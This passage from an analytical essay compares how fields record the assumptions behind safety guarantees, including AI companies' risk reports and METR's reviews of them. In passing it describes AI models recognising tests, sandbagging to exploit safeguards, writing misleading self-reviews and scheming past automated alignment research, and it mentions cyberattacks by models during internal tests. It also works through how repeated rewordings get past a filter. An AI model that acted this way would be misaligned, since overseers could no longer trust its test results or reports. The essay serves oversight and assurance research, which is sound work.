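Claim 7 is unusual because it states the assumption that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. The virtual memory entry in the seL4 list is similar, since readers have to trust that the makers found every necessary condition. Writing this assumption down gives reviewers a claim to challenge and the company a reason to defend it, though it doesn't reveal what is missing.

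The report also lists four ways in which its assessment could be wrong:

- the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes;
- capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow;
- models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes;
- some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

These are much like entries in an assumption register, since each describes how a particular claim could fail. For example, the first is directly relevant to Claim 1.

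In February 2026, Anthropic gave a rating of "very low" to the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions. Its August report raised the rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent security incidents, including three in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Recording the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change is good practice for any table of assumptions.

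### The same conclusion on different grounds

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the reasoning. It thought the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests, which would make good results less informative, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. METR was confident partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

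Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

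METR therefore agreed with Anthropic both times, but for different reasons. The weeks of safe public use in March were evidence about one model. They are weak evidence about a new model unless it resembles that one. By August, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of Model 2, which was unreleased and so could not have had a record of public use. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic considered Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on its predecessor for many internal tasks.

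Anthropic's own argument had also given capabilities more prominence. In an earlier risk report, its fourth claim was that the model had limited ability in hidden reasoning and long software tasks. In August, Anthropic put limited covert capability first. The order doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gave each claim, but it fits METR's view that the capability claim mattered most.

The assumption that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe becomes less likely to hold as a company improves its models. In a simplified example, a catastrophe requires strong covert capabilities, severe misalignment and a failure of the safeguards. If these are independent and their probabilities are 10%, 5% and 40%, the overall risk is 0.2%. A later model that certainly has the capabilities would raise the risk to 2%, even if training and safeguards were as good as before.

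The real increase could be larger, because a more capable model might also be harder for the safeguards to contain. To keep the risk at 0.2% in this example, Anthropic would have to make it ten times less likely that the model is misaligned and the safeguards also fail. It could do this by, for example, halving the chance of misalignment and cutting the chance of safeguard failure from 40% to 8%. It would also need evidence for the new figures, and METR found the existing evidence about alignment inadequate.

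Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Without methods that can, the capability assumption could fail while its wording in the report stayed the same. Anthropic would need advance warning of such a failure, much as performance indicators provide in aviation and driverless cars.

### A warning threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a threshold of this kind for a different danger, that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic's finding that the model lacked the necessary abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16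 employees.

By August Anthropic had updated its threshold. SiliconANGLE describes the concern as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic reported that it had not reached this point, but it was less confident of this than before.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. However, a threshold is of little use if the company and its reviewer cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it.

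The update also makes the two reports harder to compare. If a company changes a threshold and then reports that its models are below the new one, readers need to know whether the models would also have been below the old one. As with the warehouse robot, comparing assumptions makes sense only if the guarantee stays the same.

### How much the reviewers could see and publish

METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's comments did not affect its conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too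 much confidence in the assumption that monitoring works.

METR had far more access for its November reports. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would see information much as employees do. The company said that evaluators should hold no shares in the firm they assess, and that it wanted to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

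Greater access did not lead to equally full disclosure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

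Such a table is a reasonable compromise when publishing the evidence could cause harm. Readers know that certain evidence exists and that an outsider has examined it. But they have to trust METR's judgement, and METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A public table of assumptions could list "reviewed by METR, evidence withheld" and "evidence published" as separate statuses.

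Claude, the company's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the August report includes that review. The review may help find mistakes, but it is not independent evidence that Claude models are safe, because a model misaligned in the way the report considers could also write a misleading review.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Reviewers have examined these documents one at a time, but some safety engineers object to how the field as a whole writes them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper from the University of York, points out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power. This reasoning assumes that AI safety cases use the methods that made the older ones work. If they share only the name, the record of other industries is not evidence for them.

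The paper criticizes AI safety cases for mostly justifying finished systems, and compares AI models with aircraft engines to illustrate the problem. Engineers test an engine by firing birds into it, but they also rely on the decisions that reduced risk throughout its design when judging whether it is safe. The third counter-case in the DeepMind review is a similar criticism, that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about how the company built it and manages safety.

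Another criticism is that safety arguments can omit the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. One published template attaches the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly to test evidence. Explaining why the tests support the claim would probably require assuming that the test tasks resemble what real attackers do. In GSN, an assumption can be attached to a reasoning step, so leaving out the step makes the assumption easier to overlook.

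The paper also discusses who accepts the risk that remains after developers have done what they can. In its example, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training text. Removing all such text is impractical. Further training from human feedback reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, so developers add other protections. At each stage they should record the remaining risk, and a named person should decide whether to accept it. That person would then be responsible for assumptions such as "users will rarely get past these protections."

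Some of this criticism applies less to Anthropic's August report than to the earlier work. The report supports Claim 3 partly with evidence from how the company trained its models and from experience with previous ones. The training evidence is not strong, however, since Anthropic concludes only that its training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced this kind of misalignment. AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, whereas aircraft engineers can usually predict the effects of a design change.

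*Clear, Compelling Arguments* accepts that some established methods will not transfer well to AI. It expects formal proof to be difficult to apply to large neural networks, and it notes that AI has few of the industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive safety requirements.

### Recording what decision-makers understand

A complete list of assumptions does not help if the people who approve a system have not understood them. The chief engineer of Boeing's 737 MAX programme learned that a pilot had responded slowly in a simulator test only years after the test. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that this problem may become more common with AI. Companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and AI can write a coherent safety case that nobody in the company has thought through.

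Their August 2026 proposal adds two documents to a safety case. The first explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is logically sound, how it connects to evidence, and whether it agrees with what people know from other sources. It also lists "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth to be useful. It must explain why each one is true enough for this decision.

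That category would suit the random oracle and the 2018 debate theorem's assumption of unlimited computing power, both of which an ordinary list would have to mark as false. The proposal is to judge instead whether an assumption's difference from reality matters for a particular use. The random oracle's difference from reality did matter for the proof protocol that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked.

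The other document is a personal statement by the decision-maker. It covers four subjects: the decision itself, why the company framed it that way, the system in its surroundings, and the safety argument. For each, the decision-maker must show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They also keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters.

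Suppose an executive approves an AI agent because "monitoring will catch serious misbehaviour". A useful test would be to ask the executive what should happen if the agent's output doubled but the number of human reviewers stayed the same. An executive who had read only the summary might not realise that the approval assumed a certain amount of review time per task.

The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. They started from DeepMind's safety case, as a customer might, but removed its support for relying on human oversight. They found that looking for gaps in understanding changed the system and the decision as well as the paperwork. They also noted that AI companies do not currently give customers safety cases they can build on. Customers therefore have to guess at the kind of assumptions an aircraft supplier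 would be expected to pass on.

The evidence for the method is limited so far. The trials relied on people playing roles and on a published argument about superintelligent AI. The researchers designed tests of understanding but did not check whether the tests work on real decision-makers. A company could also have an AI draft the personal statement, so questioning the decision-maker in person would provide better evidence than the statement.

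### What laws and codes require

Neither of the two main sets of rules for safety frameworks requires companies to publish a complete list of assumptions. Stelling and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

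The code comes closest to requiring companies to state their assumptions in its rules for reports on individual models. A company has to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A good description would include many of the argument's assumptions. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the rule doesn't cover assumptions that nobody at the company has noticed, because their failure isn't foreseeable.

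California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risk from models they use internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Companies must also publish a justification when they make a material change to their framework, which should make it easier to see when they weaken a commitment.

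The fines may discourage precise disclosure. A company could be fined for exceeding a workload limit it set for human reviewers, but it faces little risk if it promises only "appropriate oversight". Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary language in most frameworks and acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability.

Outside audits could make up for some of this vagueness, because an auditor can compare a company's public statements with its internal evidence. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic cites that pledge when announcing METR's new access. However, the accord is voluntary, and a pledge to work with auditors does not oblige a company to give them a list of its assumptions.

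## What the cases have in common, and which measures they allow

In all eight cases, people have written down at least some of the assumptions behind a guarantee. The cases differ in who keeps the list and in how people learned that an assumption was false or missing from it.

| Case | Who keeps the list | How they rank entries | What they weakened or removed | How a false or missing entry came to light |
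|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Each paper states its own assumptions | By known constructions and years of failed attacks | Signatures now need only a one-way function | Published attacks, such as those on multilinear maps |
| Complexity theory | Each paper names its hypothesis | By implication | The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem | AI models found an algorithm that refuted ETH and, with it, the stronger SETH |
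| Verified software | The makers of seL4 | No ranking | The compiler, on two types of processor | A possible crash in seL4; an attack on Wi-Fi |
| Aviation and defence | The manufacturer or military project | By the hazard affected | Much of the 737 MAX's dependence on pilots' responses | Two crashes |
| Control systems | Li and colleagues, for 104 papers | By topic only | Nobody has traced this | Few safety guarantees came with assumptions about perception |
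| Debate | The researchers behind each theorem | No common order | Unlimited computing power, in exchange for other conditions | Trials with human debaters |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Supporters of the framework and their critics | By level of safety, for each part | Independent data, in one theorem about harm | Critics' counterexamples |
| AI companies' safety cases | The company | In words such as "very unlikely" | Nothing clear so far | Outside reviews |

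### Public tests and hostile searches

A cryptographer who assumes that factoring is hard can publish a large number and invite anyone to factor it. Others can check an answer in seconds, whoever found it. Complexity theorists could likewise check the algorithm that refuted both ETH and SETH without trusting the company that announced it.

Nobody could have posted a comparable challenge for Boeing's assumption about pilots, because testing it took a flight simulator, details of the software and ordinary airline crews. Outsiders have even less chance of testing claims about an AI model that its developer has not released. After decades of public attempts, the lack of a refutation is some evidence for a hardness assumption, although ETH and SETH fell anyway. For an unreleased model, it may mean only that nobody outside the company has been able to test the claim.

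It also matters whether an adversary is searching for the flaw. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a thousand. If people who make no effort to get past it send ten harmful requests a year, it will miss about one a century. An attacker who automatically tries 5,000 wordings has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent, and can then reuse it.

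Unlike a faulty aircraft sensor, an AI system might exploit weaknesses in its safeguards, for example by holding back during tests or by proposing actions whose risk a guardrail underestimates. AI companies' safety cases may therefore have to withstand an intelligent adversary, as encryption does, but their assumptions haven't been through the decades of public attacks that encryption's have. A low failure rate in ordinary tests is then weak evidence of safety.

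### Five candidate measures

The number of assumptions is an unreliable measure of progress, as two steps in the history of program obfuscation show. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai replaced newly invented assumptions with four that people had studied for years. The count went up, even though the new list had better evidence behind it. In 2022, they dropped one of the four and so assumed less, which means the lower count did reflect progress. An author can also lower the count at any time by merging two entries.

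Ordering assumption sets by implication works well for the lower bounds based on treewidth. Researchers replaced SETH with the weaker tw-SETH without changing the bounds, so the bounds still had support after ETH and SETH were refuted. The same ordering is misleading for the k × k Clique problem. Replacing the refuted ETH with the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis looks like progress under this ordering, but it also weakened the bound.

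Even when the guarantee stays fixed, an author can weaken an assumption without helping anyone. Method P for the warehouse robot assumes the sensor error is at most 0.1 m/s. Its makers could instead assume that either the error is at most 0.1 m/s or the robot is bolted to the floor. This assumption is logically weaker, and the speed limit still follows from it, but no robot in use is any safer.

A probability bound can reflect changes that don't alter an assumption's wording. As Anthropic's models become more capable, the assumption that they lack the ability to cause a catastrophe becomes less likely to hold, and the bound gets worse. But the bound depends on the probabilities people assign. In 2016 Lance Fortnow expected neither SETH nor the Unique Games Conjecture to fall soon. Anyone who gave the two equal probabilities would have given equal scores to the theorems based on them, though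 one group has since lost the conjecture it rested on and the other no longer needs its conjecture. An author can also raise the score by putting the chance that an assumption is false at 1% instead of 5%, and without failure data nobody can easily show that 1% is wrong.

Naor's classes grade assumptions by how easily someone could refute them. They correctly place factoring above the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which nobody knows how to test. But Boeing's assumption about pilots would also have received a good grade, because simulator sessions with all the alarms could have refuted it, though nobody ran them. A developer could improve a safety case's grade by replacing "the model does not hold back in tests" with "the model scores below 50% on this test". Anyone can check the new statement, but the safety argument still depends on the original one.

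The share of assumptions that someone has tested or monitors is the measure that best fits a register's purpose. The proof about Claude's Python interpreter rightly earns credit on this measure, because researchers had tested the description of Python behind it. But Boeing would also have earned credit for its simulator tests, even though they left out the alarms. The share is also easy to raise without any new testing. If four of ten assumptions have passed a test, the share is 40%. Splitting one of those four into seven raises it to ten out of 16, or 62.5%.

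An author can improve all five measures by leaving out the most doubtful assumption, even though this changes neither the system nor its risks. The count falls, the written set of assumptions becomes logically weaker, and the probability bound rises. If the assumption was hard to test, the average falsifiability grade and the share of tested assumptions also rise.

### Counterexamples to confidence scores

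Safety engineers have developed many ways to calculate confidence in an argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. For each technique, they looked for an example in which it gave an implausible result, and they found one for nine of the twelve. Two of the others came without a worked example, and the third had an example unsuitable for the purpose.

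One technique combines the evidence about each hazard into a score for the whole system. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an invented argument with 21 hazards, and the safety claim scored 0.801. They then changed the evidence about one hazard so that it counted heavily against safety. The score fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. When they then listed 19 of the hazards with good evidence as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same. Someone who started with the shorter list could therefore raise the score almost tenfold by splitting one entry into 19.

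Another of their examples is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. With a technique like this, calculated confidence would barely fall even if reviewers were almost certain that the argument had a hidden premise.

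Graydon and Holloway suggest testing such techniques before anyone relies on them. Different analysts should get similar scores for the same argument, and different acceptable arguments about one system should get similar scores. Over time, systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. Researchers could now run the first two tests on a score based on a table of AI safety assumptions, but catastrophes are too rare for the third.

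Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that these problems arise when engineers calculate confidence before checking the logic. In Assurance 2.0, every supporting claim has to be true before they calculate confidence, so the hazard with bad evidence would stop the assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument and 0.1% in the list, this gives a much more sensible 0.09% instead of 86%.

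Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about splitting entries is less convincing. One of their formulas averages the confidence in supporting claims that cover separate parts of a problem. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence. An honest assessor would lower the confidence, but an author who wanted a higher score would have a reason not to.

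They no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use either, because it always gives very low confidence in a large argument. The sum is still a valid bound, and it avoids the fault in the example with 21 hazards. If the argument needs every hazard to be under control and confidence about one of them is only 5%, the floor for the whole argument cannot exceed 5%, however the author divides the others.

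### The chance that the argument is flawed

A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for the chance that it isn't. X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report normally estimates only P(X | A). Suppose its estimate is one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, with a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

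One in 1,000 may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other papers have errors that aren't serious or obvious enough for a retraction. The cases above also include flawed arguments, such as Rompel's proof about signatures and the first version of the theorem on prover-estimator debate.

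Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle accelerators. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the reported risk.

The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, but the decision to run the machine had relied on a premise that the experts had missed.

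Correcting for the chance that a safety argument is flawed matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. The warehouse robot's listed assumptions leave a risk of up to 8% a year, and a 1% chance that the argument is flawed raises this to at most 9%. If an AI company claimed that the risk of a catastrophe was one in a million, the same 1% chance of a flaw could account for most of the total risk. Even if the probability of a catastrophe were only 1% when the argument was flawed, the total risk would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the company claimed.

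To estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For example, if these probabilities are 99.5%, 98% and 99%, P(A) is 96.5%. Checking the calculations perfectly with a program such as Lean would raise it to 97.5%, so most of the doubt would remain.

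The remaining doubt can be serious even in physics. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of the bomb's lithium-7. The explosion released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk if it doesn't depend on the same premises. The warehouse robot's gearbox provides this kind of backup for its speed sensor, and the safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments about black holes. But a reviewer can't use any of this to work out how many premises are missing from a particular list.

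### Estimating how many assumptions reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method is called capture-recapture. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed.

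Suppose two reviewers read a safety argument separately and list the assumptions it needs. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with ten in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's assumptions, which suggests that this reviewer finds about half of everything. If 15 is half, the total is 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different assumptions (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are still missing.

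The calculation requires that each reviewer is equally likely to find an assumption whether or not the other finds it. Reviewers with the same training may overlook the same assumptions. Suppose the argument also needs 20 assumptions about chip manufacturing, and both reviewers are software engineers who would never think of them. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, with 25 missing instead of five. The estimate can also be too low when some assumptions are harder to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones.

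Experience with software confirms that the estimates tend to be too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that real inspections do not fully meet the method's conditions, so it underestimates how many faults remain. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

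With assumptions, someone must also decide whether two reviewers have found the same one. If an editor decides that two of the ten matches pair different assumptions, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5, and the estimated number missing rises from five to about ten. An author who wanted a reassuring figure could lower both estimates by counting more entries as matches.

The method is still worth using, because it takes little effort and a high estimate is a clear warning. Reviews like that of DeepMind's safety case already produce the lists the method uses, because reviewers first note their concerns separately. A low estimate would be much weaker evidence than a high one, especially if the reviewers had similar backgrounds.

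### Searching for reasons to doubt

To find the missing assumptions, reviewers can look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which could apply to the warehouse robot as follows:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, such as a report that a forklift towed the robot at 3 m/s.
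- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the speed records may come from the same sensor that they are supposed to check.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning. All the tests may have taken place on level floors, while the warehouse has ramps.

Eliminative argumentation builds a whole safety case out of such doubts. Engineers try to identify every reason the claim could be false, then eliminate as many as they can. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as the "absence of doubt". The approach is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who collect only supporting evidence can easily stop too soon. But counting eliminated doubts would be no better than counting assumptions, because an author could raise the count by adding doubts that are easy to answer.

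Assurance 2.0 keeps the ordinary positive argument and attaches defeaters, which are recorded doubts, to it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that a reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as a feeling that something is missing. Until someone resolves the doubt, the claim it points to is unsupported, and so is any claim that depends on it. The team can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the argument or the system, or accept the doubt as a residual risk if it is small enough. The record stays in the safety case, so later reviewers can see who raised the doubt and how the team answered it.

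Barrett and colleagues note that a strict version of this rule would stop developers from deploying a system while any potential defeater was still open. The Boeing test pilot's ten-second response in 2012 would have counted as a defeater. Boeing could have answered that the manoeuvre was unusually demanding, but it would have had to record that answer before claiming the aircraft was safe.

These rules apply once someone has raised a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the systematic search for defeaters to the search for hazards in a system, and leave it to a separate document. But whenever an argument divides a problem into cases, a reviewer needs no special insight to object that the division may have overlooked some. This objection would naturally apply to Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient.

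### Language models as reviewers

Language models can suggest doubts about an argument quickly and cheaply. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two evaluations of a tool that does this. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 model-written doubts, or defeaters. About 52% concretely described the problem, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered, while about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In the other, eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety arguments and added about 32% of its suggestions to them.

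In that second evaluation, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone found about 30%. If both found the remaining 47%, people found 70 of every 100 defeaters on the combined list and the model found 77. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 115, so about 15 would be missing for every 100 on the list. The true number could be higher if people and the model tend to miss the same defeaters, or if people saw the model's suggestions before finishing their own lists.

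Two trials from 2026 tested models on unstated assumptions in software. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) used requirements such as "The system shall process user requests quickly", which doesn't specify how quickly. It defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything a competent software architect would have to take as true to implement it that the requirement doesn't state. The paper's system found 78% of the assumptions human annotators identified, and 81% of its suggestions were correct.

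*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examines the choices a language model makes when it writes code from an incomplete request. Asked for a login system, for example, a model may store passwords with an outdated method that the request never mentioned. The code can pass its tests and still be insecure. On 180 programming tasks, a combination of models scored 0.816 at finding such assumptions, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best score fell to 0.66 when a model also had to name the same design decision as the reference answer.

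Both trials compare the models' answers with an existing list of assumptions. A model loses no points for failing to find an assumption that isn't on the list, so the scores don't measure how well the models find assumptions that everyone has overlooked. Software requirements and short programs are also easier to check than an argument about an AI's motives.

Using AI reviewers for AI safety arguments brings a further difficulty. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that their successors are safe. They argue that the plan could produce badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

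In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper has a 20% chance of clearing a scheming agent and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. If there is also a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten papers clear a scheming agent, the chance rises to about 5%.

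Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why this may be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can produce far more research than people, which makes it harder for reviewers to see which results depend on each other.

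The same problem would affect an estimate of how many assumptions are missing. Two copies of one model may list the same assumptions because they work the same way. If each lists 20, with 19 in common, the capture-recapture estimate is about 21 in total. The copies found 21 between them, so the list appears complete even if it isn't. A person and a model, or models from different companies, would probably give a more useful comparison, though they may also have learned from many of the same texts.

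Bowkis and colleagues also propose a more direct test. One team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The organisers know how many errors are there, so they don't have to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers. The same method could work for assumptions. If organisers removed 20 necessary assumptions from a set of safety arguments and the reviewers recovered 12, the detection rate would be 60%. Reviewers might find a smaller share of the assumptions missing from real arguments, because organisers can remove only assumptions somebody has already thought of.
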